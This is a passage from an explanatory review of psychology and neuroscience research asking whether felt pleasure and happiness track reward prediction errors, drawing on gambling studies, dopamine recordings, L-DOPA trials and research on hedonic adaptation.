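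The gambles also don't show whether players compared a result with the average or with the outcome they missed. With two equally likely outcomes, the prediction error is always half the difference between the outcome the player got and the one she missed. Rutledge and colleagues note that winning nothing lowered happiness when the alternative was winning £2 and raised it when the alternative was losing £2, which either comparison could explain.

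In brain scans of the 26 volunteers, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, rose with the same three quantities and predicted later ratings. But a statistical test found no sign that this activity transmitted the effect of wins and losses to happiness, so it is still unclear how the ratings arise. The results are better evidence that the quantities correlate with the feeling than that this brain signal is the feeling.

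### Exam results and car races

An unexpected win feels better than an expected win of the same size, and an unexpected loss feels worse than an expected one. The psychologist Barbara Mellers reported this pattern in 1997, and other researchers have since looked for it outside gambling experiments.

*The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), a University of Miami study, examined feelings about exam marks, which matter more to students than small sums of money. William Villano, Aaron Heller and their colleagues asked 249 psychology students to predict their marks shortly after each midterm exam. After seeing their real marks, the students rated their feelings on their phones every 45 minutes for up to eight hours. Their feelings depended much more on the difference between the mark and the prediction than on the mark itself. The researchers checked the result on 156 students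 whose data they had set aside. Among these students, the mark had no detectable effect on positive feelings beyond the effect of the difference. It did have a small effect on negative feelings, so students felt slightly worse after a bad mark even when they had predicted it.

Expectations offset more of the outcome's effect on happiness here than in the gambling experiments. But the researchers recorded the students' expectations rather than assigning them. A student who predicts a high mark probably also wants or needs one, so a disappointing mark may feel bad because it falls short of a goal rather than a prediction, as Carver and Scheier's theory implies. Separating the two effects would require students whose predictions differ from their targets.

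Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked which kind of surprise affects happiness. Their 75 volunteers bet on one of two cars in each of 160 races. The screen showed each car's prize, which changed at random from race to race, but the volunteers had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In half of the races, the same car had an 80% chance of winning throughout, and in the other half, the two cars swapped odds every 20 races.

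If a player thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning and it wins, her error about the probability is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, whatever the prize. Her error about the reward is +2 if the prize is 10 points (10 − 8) and +16 if it is 80 points (80 − 64). In both halves of the experiment, happiness followed the error about the probability more closely than the error about the reward. The players did care about the prizes, since they often bet on the less likely car when its prize was large enough to make up for the odds.

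Players could learn something about the car from a win, but a big prize gave them no information about the next race. The result therefore fits the idea that feelings track information an animal can learn from. It is hard to reconcile with a simple TD theory, because in a game played for points a larger prize produces a larger prediction error. A defender of the theory could reply that the players' real reward was winning the race. This is plausible, since nearly everyone was happier after a win than after a loss, but it makes the theory hard to test without independent evidence of what a person finds rewarding.

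Happiness also didn't adjust to the environment as learning did. The players learned about three times as fast when the cars kept swapping roles, so older races had less influence on their bets, but the influence of those races on their happiness didn't shrink in the same way. Happiness may therefore depend on the errors that drive learning but not on the same memory.

### Depression and anxiety

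Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, fitted the gambling formula to data from 44 people in a laboratory, two online samples of 747 and 235, and a clinical sample of 116. Their version included an extra term for mood that drifts up or down over the session. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected value in every dataset, and the formula explained between 47% and 69% of the variation in ratings.

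Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the researchers used questionnaires to separate the symptoms they share from those specific to each. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, and people with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more. Neither set of symptoms was related to the weights on guaranteed rewards or expected value. The effects were small, and the one for anxiety was reliable only after the researchers pooled 1,026 people from the three non-clinical datasets.

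An earlier study, *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* (Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2017), reported that depression didn't reduce the emotional effect of reward prediction errors in a laboratory group or in 1,833 phone users. Wang and colleagues suggest that the opposite effects of depression and anxiety cancelled out in studies that didn't separate them.

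*Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* (Wang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) found a change in a different weight. Adolescent inpatients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had a weaker mood response to certain rewards than other patients or healthy adolescents did. The weights can change separately, which is some evidence that the ratings have more than one ingredient. If a single quantity produced the ratings, a condition that dulls feeling would probably shrink all the weights together.

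### Three theories that make similar predictions

*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) compares three theories, in which valence depends on reward, on prediction errors, or on counterfactual comparison with what another choice would have brought. The third theory could explain why an investor may be pleased with a modest return when other stocks have crashed but annoyed by the same return when they have soared.

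The three theories are hard to separate because evidence for one is often evidence for another. All three predict that a larger reward feels better. Missed outcomes also shape expectations. An investor who sees the stocks he passed up crash, for example, will conclude that losses were likely. Expectations can in turn serve as counterfactuals, as when someone regrets a missed promotion because she thinks harder work would have earned it.

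Parr and colleagues separated the theories of valence by the pattern of effects that each predicts. In the simplest case, researchers measure how much ratings change with the reward $r$ and with the expected reward $V$. If valence is reward, only $r$ has an effect. If valence is prediction error, $r$ and $V$ have equal and opposite effects. The method finds how much of each pattern to add together to match the measured effects.

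Suppose ratings rise by 0.8 for each unit of reward and fall by 0.2 for each unit of expected reward. Prediction error is reward minus expected reward, so the prediction-error theory accounts for the fall of 0.2 and an equal rise of 0.2. Reward alone accounts for the remaining rise of 0.6. The sizes of the effects total 1.0, so the error theory's share is 0.4 and the reward theory's is 0.6. Parr and colleagues used seven variables instead of two, including the reward from the option not chosen.

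The method therefore counts whatever the comparisons don't cancel as an effect of reward, so its results depend on how well researchers know what people expected. Parr and colleagues inferred expectations from the players' choices, and if those estimates are noisy, the measured effect of expectation will tend to be too small and the share attributed to reward too large.

The first study analysed data from 79 of the 101 students recruited. On each trial, a student chose one of two images and then saw the payoffs of both. The shares were 0.50 for prediction error, 0.24 for counterfactual comparison and 0.18 for reward. The share for prediction error was clearly larger than the share for reward, but its lead over counterfactual comparison was uncertain.

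Part of the 0.50 comes from the quantity in Bennett and colleagues' theory of mood, which compares an outcome with the average of both options, weighted by how likely the person was to choose each. If the person had a probability $p$ of making the choice, this quantity is

$$r_{\text{chosen}} - \left[\,p\,r_{\text{chosen}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{unchosen}}\right] = (1-p)\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{unchosen}})$$

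When both outcomes are on the screen, this term is therefore a counterfactual comparison that counts for more after an unlikely choice. Parr and colleagues classify it as a prediction error, with a share of 0.15. If they classified it as a counterfactual comparison instead, the two theories would have nearly equal shares, roughly 0.36 and 0.39.

The study also bears on the TD theorist's reply about good offers. After making a choice, students felt better the more they expected to win from it. Parr and colleagues found no reliable sign that students compared this expected amount with their usual winnings. This supports the theory that valence represents value, at least for the pleasure of looking forward to something.

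Comparisons can also involve other people, who are not part of any of the three theories. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* that people's happiness depended on a partner's rewards as well as their own. Unequal outcomes made people less happy on average, even when they got more than their partner.

### Changing the question

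Parr and colleagues recruited 191 people for their second study and analysed data from 120. The results were almost the reverse of the first study's. Reward had a share of 0.71, counterfactual comparison 0.09 and prediction error 0.04. The prediction-error share came entirely from Bennett and colleagues' quantity. The ordinary prediction error, which is the outcome minus what the person expected from that option, had no reliable share.

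In the first study, people rated how they felt at the moment. In the second, they rated how the option they chose or the outcome they got made them feel. Parr and colleagues suggest that the new question drew attention to the outcome itself and away from expectations and missed chances. They had expected the change to favour reward, which makes the explanation more credible. But the studies differed in other ways too:

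| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | How they felt at the moment | How the choice or outcome made them feel |
| Possible outcomes | Whole dollars from −5 to +5 | +$2 or −$2 |
| Odds | Fixed | Drifting over time |
| Timing of ratings | After choices and after outcomes, mixed together | After choices in one block, after outcomes in the other |
| People analysed | 79 students, mean age 20 | 120 US adults, mean age 37 |
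| Share of prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Share of counterfactual comparison | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Share of reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Any of these differences could have contributed. When all wins and losses are the same size, people may simply rate wins as good and losses as bad. Drifting odds may also make players' expectations vaguer and harder for researchers to estimate. An experiment that asked both questions in the same game would show how much the wording matters.

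If the wording is responsible, the first question may measure something closer to mood, and the second the reaction to a single event. The results would then fit Daswani and Leike's view that pleasure is reward and happiness is the TD error. Alternatively, asking people how a $2 win made them feel may prompt them to judge how good a $2 win is, which they could do without feeling much, like the calm chess player. Either way, expectations can affect reactions to single outcomes. In Parr and colleagues' third study, a random sum that people might have received instead lowered their ratings of what they did receive.

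### Dull games and early wins

All the gambling experiments used small stakes. The largest prize in Rutledge and colleagues' laboratory was £3, and Parr and colleagues' students took home $2 to $6. Such games probably produce weak and simple feelings, as Parr and colleagues acknowledge. The exam study suggests that surprise still matters when the stakes are higher, but it can't show whether this is also true of serious illness or lasting poverty.

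Mood also tends to fall during repetitive tasks. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* reports a steady decline during a gambling task with random outcomes, and Jangraw and colleagues (2023) found a similar decline during rest and simple tasks. This decline makes it harder to test theories in which happiness follows the level of reward. Winnings usually grow during a game, so growing boredom could hide any happiness from having more money. The 26 volunteers who ended up richer but no happier may have been pleased with the money and tired of the game. The decline has less effect on the evidence for prediction errors, because good and bad surprises are about as common late in a session as early on.

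The gambling formula also assumes that recent rounds matter most. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* proposes that people expect the average of everything they have won so far, and that their mood depends partly on the sum of these expectations. The first outcome is part of every average, so it counts most. After three rounds, if earlier expectations don't fade, its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, compared with 0.83 for the second outcome and 0.33 for the third. This formula predicted ratings better than the standard one in random games, in games with winning and losing streaks, and in both depressed and healthy volunteers. The improvement was slight in the random game, where the typical squared error fell from 0.0171 to 0.0165, but larger in depressed adolescents, where it fell from 0.0072 to 0.0043.

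If mood reflects average winnings, it carries information about how good things have generally been, which a theory based only on prediction errors leaves out. But in *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect*, people's ratings rose with recent prediction errors and were not significantly affected by their average rate of earning.

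## Whether dopamine's prediction errors are felt

Happiness ratings alone can't show how the brain produces a feeling. Dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like the TD error, which seems to give the TD theory an advantage over its rivals here, but a signal can match the formula without being felt.

### A light and a drop of juice

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the errors of a TD algorithm. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the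 juice was due, more than a second after the light.

The always-left agent's errors move from the payout to the light in the same way. If the light came on but no payout followed, the error would be 0 − 10 = −10.

Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded this way, and they responded alike to juice and a morsel of apple. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth didn't produce the same bursts. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons detect the "goodness" of events relative to what the animal has learned to predict.

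Later experiments showed that the bursts affect learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because it already expects the food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in a similar situation. The rats then learned about the second cue, as they would have if the food had surprised them. Other researchers found that briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing reward. These experiments are good evidence that the brain uses the bursts as errors. However, an error can correct an animal's expectations whether or not the animal feels it, so other evidence is needed to tell whether these errors are felt.

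### Adding dopamine

The most direct test is to change dopamine and ask people how they feel. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being* (Rutledge and colleagues, 2015), thirty healthy adults played a gambling game twice, once on a placebo and once on L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. They repeatedly rated how happy they were. On the placebo, they were happier after large wins than after small ones. On L-DOPA, small wins made them happier than on the placebo, and as happy as large wins did, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015).

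The drug changed how people felt about a win without changing the money or the odds, which is better evidence of a cause than a fitted formula. But the TD theory doesn't straightforwardly predict the pattern. If L-DOPA enlarged every burst by the same proportion, large wins should have felt better too. Rutledge and colleagues speculate that dopamine release was similar for all wins on the drug. If so, the feeling followed the amount of dopamine, but that amount no longer reflected the size of the error. On the drug, players also gambled more often for gains, regardless of how much larger the possible prize was than the safe one. The drug may therefore have made gains more attractive, which could explain the extra happiness.

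Other researchers have found no effect on mood. In *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012) gave 48 healthy volunteers a placebo, 100 mg or 200 mg of L-DOPA (16 per group). Neither dose improved mood over the next 165 minutes, and the higher one caused mild nausea. They also listed earlier trials of drugs that act fairly selectively on dopamine. None had improved healthy people's mood, and a few had made it worse.

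The two results are compatible if L-DOPA enlarges the bursts that good surprises trigger. Rutledge's players rated their happiness just after wins and losses, whereas the mood questionnaire wasn't tied to any event. Some of the other drugs on the list stimulate dopamine receptors directly, whether or not anything surprising has happened, so they mimic an error signal poorly. The groups were also small, and Liggins and colleagues calculate that confirming even the largest effect they saw would have taken 138 people. Their results are strong evidence against the old idea that more dopamine simply means more pleasure, but weaker evidence against the idea that people feel the bursts.

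Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, found that people given L-DOPA while imagining pleasant future events later expected more pleasure from those events. This fits dopamine's role in learning, since a larger prediction error while imagining a holiday would raise the holiday's stored value. On the TD theory of feeling, though, the higher expectation should make the holiday itself slightly less enjoyable.

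### Recordings from awake patients

*A computational approach to “free will” constrained by the games we play* describes a study by Zaghloul and colleagues of patients who were awake while surgeons implanted electrodes to treat their Parkinson's disease. The patients played a gambling game while a probe recorded neurons in the substantia nigra, one of the areas that contain dopamine cells.

Kishida and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release itself, several times a second, in the human striatum while players bet a share of their money on a market whose price then rose or fell. When players bet nearly everything, dopamine rose after good surprises and fell after bad ones, as the TD theory predicts. When they bet less, the response shrank, and with small bets it reversed. If a player has $100 and the price rises by 20%, a $90 bet wins her $18 and misses the $2 she would have won by betting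 the rest. A $10 bet wins $2 and misses $18. A signal that subtracts the missed gain from the actual one would be +16 in the first case and −16 in the second, although she made money both times.

Many people would feel the same way about a tiny bet on a soaring market. Kishida and colleagues wrote that this combination of actual and possible outcomes is "consistent with how one should 'feel'". *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* quotes the remark, calls it a "lofty possibility", and suggests that the signals about missed outcomes come from a paired system suited to predicting unpleasant events. The remark is about how players should feel, so it is weaker evidence than the players' own ratings would be. The recordings also fit a counterfactual theory of valence better than the plain TD theory, because the error in the player's own winnings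 is positive in both cases.

Kishida and Sands (2021), in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, turned the idea into a theory of conscious feeling. They start from the neuroscientists Edelman and Tononi's proposal that conscious experience depends on a "dynamic core", a constantly changing network of interacting brain regions. Kishida and Sands think this network could represent what is happening and in what context, but lacks anything that makes the experience good or bad. They add dopamine, which carries reward prediction errors, and a parallel system that learns about unpleasant outcomes. In their theory, the two systems interact to signal how good or bad something is and how much it matters.

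Kishida and Sands say that dopamine alone can't explain emotional experience. In their account, dopamine's prediction errors give value to whatever the network represents, so a burst of dopamine that didn't reach the network would presumably not be felt. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. For example, if a drug raised dopamine without improving someone's mood, it could be because the rest of the network hadn't responded.

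Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured rapid changes in dopamine in the noses of healthy people, without surgery. As the volunteers learned to predict a drink or a sum of money, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue, as it had in Schultz's monkeys. When the researchers changed the amount or timing of the money without warning, the pattern quickly adjusted. Dopamine in the nose may not match dopamine in the striatum from moment to moment, but the method would let researchers collect happiness ratings from healthy people while measuring an error signal.

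### Sweet tastes without dopamine

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and researchers use these reactions to measure how much a rat enjoys a taste. Liggins and colleagues summarise evidence that neither drugs that block dopamine nor damage to the dopamine system changes these reactions, although animals with less dopamine are less willing to work for rewards. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), therefore separates "liking" a reward from "wanting" it, and connects dopamine with wanting. He reports that when amphetamine or L-DOPA releases a surge of dopamine in people, the size of the surge correlates well with how much more of the drug they want but poorly with how much they like it.

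This is the best evidence against the claim that all pleasure is a dopamine prediction error. A rat might lick its lips by reflex without enjoying anything, but Berridge's evidence from people doesn't depend on facial reactions. The evidence is weaker against the narrower theories of Daswani and Leike and of Broekens, which don't use prediction errors to explain why sugar tastes good. If they are right, losing dopamine should reduce the happiness of getting an unexpected sweet, which lip-licking may not measure.

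### Low mood with normal errors

Depressed people often say that they no longer enjoy things. If prediction errors produce feelings, we might expect depressed people to have weaker error signals. In a 2017 study, Rutledge and colleagues scanned 32 people with moderate depression and 20 without while they chose between lotteries that could win or lose £1. The odds were known, so nobody had to learn anything. A lottery with a 75% chance of winning is worth 50p on average, so the error is +50p after a win and −£1.50 after a loss. Activity in the ventral striatum followed these errors about equally in both groups. Within the depressed group, people who reported less enjoyment of life didn't have weaker signals.

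The same study used the happiness formula, in which a constant, $w_0$, is the level around which ratings move. This constant was lower in people with worse symptoms, with a correlation of −0.54 among 74 people in the laboratory and −0.30 among 1,833 phone users. Depressed players therefore reacted normally to wins and losses, but their ratings moved around a lower level.

This is a problem for theories that treat lasting moods as nothing but accumulated errors, because something else must set the starting point. It is little problem for the claim that people feel individual errors, since the brain signal and the emotional reaction were both normal, as one would expect if the claim were true. The brain evidence is also limited, because the scanner measured blood oxygen, which depends on more than dopamine, and a group of 52 people may be too small to reveal a modest difference. Other researchers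 have found weaker signals in depressed people during learning tasks.

### Errors about things without value

A more basic difficulty is that dopamine may signal more than value. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews studies of rats and people which suggest that brief changes in dopamine also carry information about features of a reward that don't affect its value, such as which of two equally good foods has arrived.

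Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, presented 14 rats with neutral cues and no reward. The cues came in fixed pairs, with A always before B and C before D. Every cue produced a peak of dopamine at first. The peaks for B and D then faded faster than those for A and C, as would happen if the rats had learned to predict them. In a second group of five rats, the researchers later reversed the order, so that B and D came unpredicted, and their peaks returned at once. The dopamine behaved as an error signal even without reward or punishment.

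Experiments with artificial dopamine bursts support the same conclusion. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which. The rats learned to connect cues with the events that came next, but the cues didn't become valuable to them.

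A prediction error about a neutral cue can be large or small, but it doesn't mean that things are better or worse than expected. If rats feel all their dopamine errors as pleasure, they should enjoy an unannounced neutral cue. They might, since animals explore new things, but then the TD theory becomes a theory of surprise. If rats feel only the errors about value, some other part of the brain has to separate those errors from the rest, and dopamine release alone doesn't determine the feeling.

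Another finding could help the TD theory explain expected pleasures. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments in which rats' dopamine rose steadily as they approached a reward they fully expected. An ordinary TD error should stay at zero there, as it did for the bather waiting for the seven o'clock shower. But if the brain's estimate of value climbs more steeply near the goal than discounting implies, each step brings a small positive error. With a discount of 0.9 and estimates of 5, 6 and 8 at successive steps, the errors are 5.4 − 5 = +0.4 and 7.2 − 6 = +1.2. Looking forward to a familiar reward could then feel better and better, although the pleasure would still come before the shower. Researchers disagree about what these ramps are, and some think they reflect value or motivation.

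Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also expect researchers to either substantially improve the temporal-difference (TD) framework or abandon it. Some of the proposed replacements have no single value signal that a feeling could correspond to.

### An error signal other than dopamine

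Defenders of the TD theory can reply that it never depended on dopamine. In the theory, a feeling corresponds to a quantity, which the brain might compute in several places. Liggins and colleagues suggest that serotonin, the brain's own opioids or other chemicals may be closer to what lifts mood after a drug. If one of these systems carries a TD error, the rats' reactions to sugar and the failed L-DOPA trial do not count against the theory.

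The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the evidence that made the theory attractive. The monkey recordings would show that the brain computes something like a TD error, but not whether anyone feels it. Most of the remaining support comes from the happiness ratings, which fit a mixture of quantities. The reply also makes the theory hard to refute until someone names the signal, because a drug that fails to change people's feelings might have acted on the wrong chemical. A convincing candidate signal would have to shift from the reward to the cue as dopamine does, and altering it would have to change how good a surprise feels.

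The reply is hardest to use for someone who holds, as Berg does, that valence is nothing more than prediction error. On that view, an error is felt wherever a learning system uses one, so dopamine's errors should be felt too. If they aren't, Berg would need to explain what felt errors have that dopamine's lack, and that feature would then be part of valence.

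## What hedonic adaptation shows

Theories that tie valence to prediction error also draw support from hedonic adaptation, the fading of a pleasure or displeasure while its cause persists. The pleasure of a pay rise fades even though the money keeps coming, and a noisy street becomes less annoying even though the traffic is just as heavy. Prediction errors also fade once expectations catch up with events, so supporters of the error theory infer that valence measures how things compare with what a person expects.

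The inference could fail in two places. Feelings might not fade as errors do, or they might fade for some other reason.

### How fast an error fades

Suppose a reward permanently rises by 10 and the agent's learning rate is 0.1. The first error is 10. The agent then moves its expectation a tenth of the way towards the new reward, which leaves an error of 9, and the next trial leaves 8.1. After $n$ trials,

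$$\delta_n = 10 \times (1 - 0.1)^n$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, an initial error of 10 falls to 3.5 after ten trials and 1.2 after twenty, halving about every 6.6 trials. The errors sum to 10/0.1 = 100. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error takes 69 trials to halve and the sum is 1,000. So if valence is the error, slower learners get more total pleasure from a lasting improvement and suffer more in total from a lasting loss.

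The agent takes longer to get used to a steady stream of rewards. If it receives the extra 10 at every step and its discount is 0.9, its value estimate has to rise by 100. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta(1-\gamma) = 0.99$, so the error takes 69 steps to halve even at the faster learning rate.

We can't use this arithmetic to predict how many weeks a pay rise should please someone, because a trial could be a payday, a purchase or a passing thought about money. It does imply that the feeling fades to zero, after losses as well as gains. Daswani and Leike see people's return to a usual level of happiness as support for their definition, but concede that the definition doesn't explain why this level differs from person to person.

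### Lottery winners

In the best-known study of hedonic adaptation, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in several everyday events.

With 22 people in each group, a study would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation less than 40% of the time, so failing to find a difference between the winners and the comparison group is weak evidence that the winners had adapted. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group. Diener, Lucas and Scollon, in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), recalculated that gap as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large.

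Later lottery studies are larger, and their results are mixed. Gardner and Oswald's *Money and Mental Wellbeing* followed Britons who won between £1,000 and £120,000 and found that their mental wellbeing had improved two years later. Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* found that wins in Germany raised people's satisfaction with their income. The World Database of Happiness records earlier figures from the same researchers for 198 winners. Compared with people who won small sums, large winners became slightly less satisfied over the first 18 months and more satisfied by the third year. An error theory instead predicts a jump followed by a decline, though the delayed rise could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

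Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, large winners were still more satisfied with their lives than other players more than ten years after winning. They had kept much of the money, and many worked fewer hours. They rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

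Lindqvist suspects that happiness ratings mostly reflect how people feel at the moment, while satisfaction ratings mostly reflect whether they have what they think they can ask of life. If so, the Swedish results are compatible with the error theory. The winners' feelings may have returned to normal while their judgment of their lives stayed higher, as a chess player can judge a position good without feeling much. But the survey may have been too small to detect a modest lasting effect on happiness, so the happiness result doesn't show full adaptation.

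### Losses that last

Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, avoid the main weakness of the 1978 study. Diener and colleagues review several from a large German panel and other national surveys:

| Event | What happened to life satisfaction on average |
|---|---|
| Marriage | A short rise, then a fairly quick return to the earlier level |
| Death of a spouse | A deep fall, with a slow and not quite complete recovery over about eight years |
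| Unemployment | A lasting fall, which persisted even after people found new jobs |
| Disability | A moderate to large fall, with very little recovery over about seven years |

People officially certified as completely disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level of satisfaction. People also varied a lot around the averages. Among those who married, the people who reacted most happily tended to stay above their old level for years, while others had a lasting drop in satisfaction.

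The error theory has trouble explaining why the effect of the good change faded faster than the effects of the bad ones. If most people learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones, as Eldar and colleagues suggest, the opposite should happen. With learning rates of 0.2 for disappointments and 0.1 for pleasant surprises, the pain of a lasting loss fades about twice as fast as the pleasure of a lasting gain, with a half-life of 3.1 trials instead of 6.6. Unemployment also brings new disappointments, such as rejections and shrinking savings, which could explain why dissatisfaction persists for a while. But a person who has been out of work for years learns to expect rejections too, and these disappointments don't explain why satisfaction stays low after someone finds a job.

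The defender can also return to the difference between judging a life and feeling something. Diener and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but happiness as their strongest emotion two months later. They leave open whether satisfaction adapts more slowly than emotion. If it does, the panel studies are a poor test of theories of momentary valence, and so are studies of satisfaction that seem to show adaptation.

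The level of well-being people return to also matters. Across many kinds of measurement, about three quarters of the samples that Diener and his co-author reviewed reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion. An average prediction error of zero doesn't predict this, but an average kept positive by cautious learning would. National wealth also strongly predicts a country's well-being, whereas changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. If people adapted completely, only the changes would matter. Countries differ in many other ways, including perhaps how their people answer surveys, so the panel studies are better evidence.

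### Pain that everyone expects

Someone who has had a bad back for ten years expects it to hurt each morning, and it still does. Daswani and Leike can accept this because they equate pain with negative reward, but they would expect the person's happiness to recover. In *Chronic pain*, an analysis of a British group followed since birth, people with chronic pain at 44 were less satisfied with their lives at 46 and 50 than people without it, even after adjustment for their earlier satisfaction. Short-term pain at 44 had no detectable link with satisfaction by 50.

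McNamee and Mendolia (2014), in *The effect of chronic pain on life satisfaction*, estimate from Australian data that making up for chronic pain would take about US$640 a day in extra income. This kind of calculation divides the effect of pain by the effect of income, so a small effect of income on satisfaction would also make the figure large.

In laboratory studies, when researchers apply the same painful stimulus repeatedly or for a long time, many people find it less painful over time, but others find it more painful. *Stable individual differences in habituation and sensitization to prolonged painful stimulation* (2025) reports that some samples consist mostly of one group and others split almost evenly. According to *Measuring pain and nociception*, pain is more likely to fade when the stimulus is barely painful and to grow when it is intense. Prediction error can shrink as a stimulus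 becomes familiar, which could explain why pain fades, but familiarity doesn't explain why it grows.

Expectations move pain towards the expected level, as in the experiments with wine and painkillers. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* reports that people's judgments of intensity depended on what they expected and how confident they were, which is consistent with the brain combining the incoming signal with a forecast. Suppose a stimulus has a strength of 8, a person expects 6, and the brain weights the two equally. The combined estimate is then 7 and the prediction error is 2. If the person expects 8, the combined estimate is 8 and the error is zero. Pain can therefore hurt as much as expected if it follows the combined estimate, but not if it follows the error.

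A plausible reason for pain to last is that an injury such as a broken ankle needs protection until it heals, even after the injured person has learned that it is there. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, model recovery as a control problem, in which an internal system keeps track of the injury and holds back actions that would make it worse. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* reports an experiment that distinguishes pain from errors in predicting relief. Volunteers in continuous pain learned how to end it, and activity in the dorsal putamen, part of the striatum, tracked these errors. The pain persisted between errors, though the brain reduced it somewhat when there was more to learn about relief.

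*Dysregulated Pain–Autonomic Responses in Patients With Nonspecific Chronic Low Back Pain* (2026) did not find that patients were generally less able than healthy people to get used to painful stimuli, though studies of other pain conditions have found such a difference.

### Other reasons for a feeling to fade

Where feelings do fade, processes other than learning could be responsible. The simplest is satiation, in which repeating a particular stimulus weakens the response to it. A person stops noticing the smell of a room and enjoys a tenth chocolate less than the first, and neither change comes from correcting a wrong forecast. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies this idea to rewards in general. Habituation implies that repeating a reward weakens the response to it, whereas reinforcement theory implies that repetition strengthens the behaviour that earned the reward. Satiation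 is a better explanation for the fading pleasure of chocolate than for adaptation to marriage or a salary.

People may also change how they use the scale, so their ratings can adapt even when their feelings haven't. Someone who loses the use of her legs might rate her mood a 7 both before and after, but mean "good for someone in my position" the second time. Daswani and Leike themselves suggest that people learn to call different levels of happiness "feeling happy" depending on their surroundings.

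Carver and Scheier explain hedonic adaptation as the result of a rising standard. A woman who gets a pay rise may stay pleased with it after she has come to expect it, and lose the pleasure only when her friends' salaries persuade her that she needs more.

Finally, the body may produce a slow, opposite reaction that gradually cancels the first, as in opponent-process theory. The original pleasure is then still present, along with something unpleasant.

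An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by letting a feeling fade and then changing one thing. If the feeling is a prediction error, the changes below should make no difference, provided the person knows about each one well in advance and has already taken it into account.

| Explanation | Change or measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Stop the pleasure for a while, then bring it back on the announced day | The pleasure returns at nearly its first strength |
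| Shifted scale | Measure signs of feeling that need no numbers, such as facial expressions | Ratings have fallen but the other signs haven't |
| Rising standard | Lower the person's target without changing what she expects to get | She feels better again |
| Opposite reaction | End the pleasure at the announced time | An unpleasant feeling follows |

The 1978 finding that lottery winners enjoyed everyday events less is compatible with several of these explanations. Winning a lottery would hardly have raised their expectations for breakfast, so a simple prediction error about breakfast is an unlikely cause. A higher standard, or a scale stretched to include winning a fortune, would explain the finding more easily.

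### Why a designer might build in adaptation

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) argue that evolution lets good feelings fade, even when the good things that caused them remain, because this makes happiness more useful for comparing options. In their model, happiness can only vary between a fixed minimum and maximum, because a brain is finite, and people can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by too little. The eye has similar limits, and it copes by widening its pupil in the dark.

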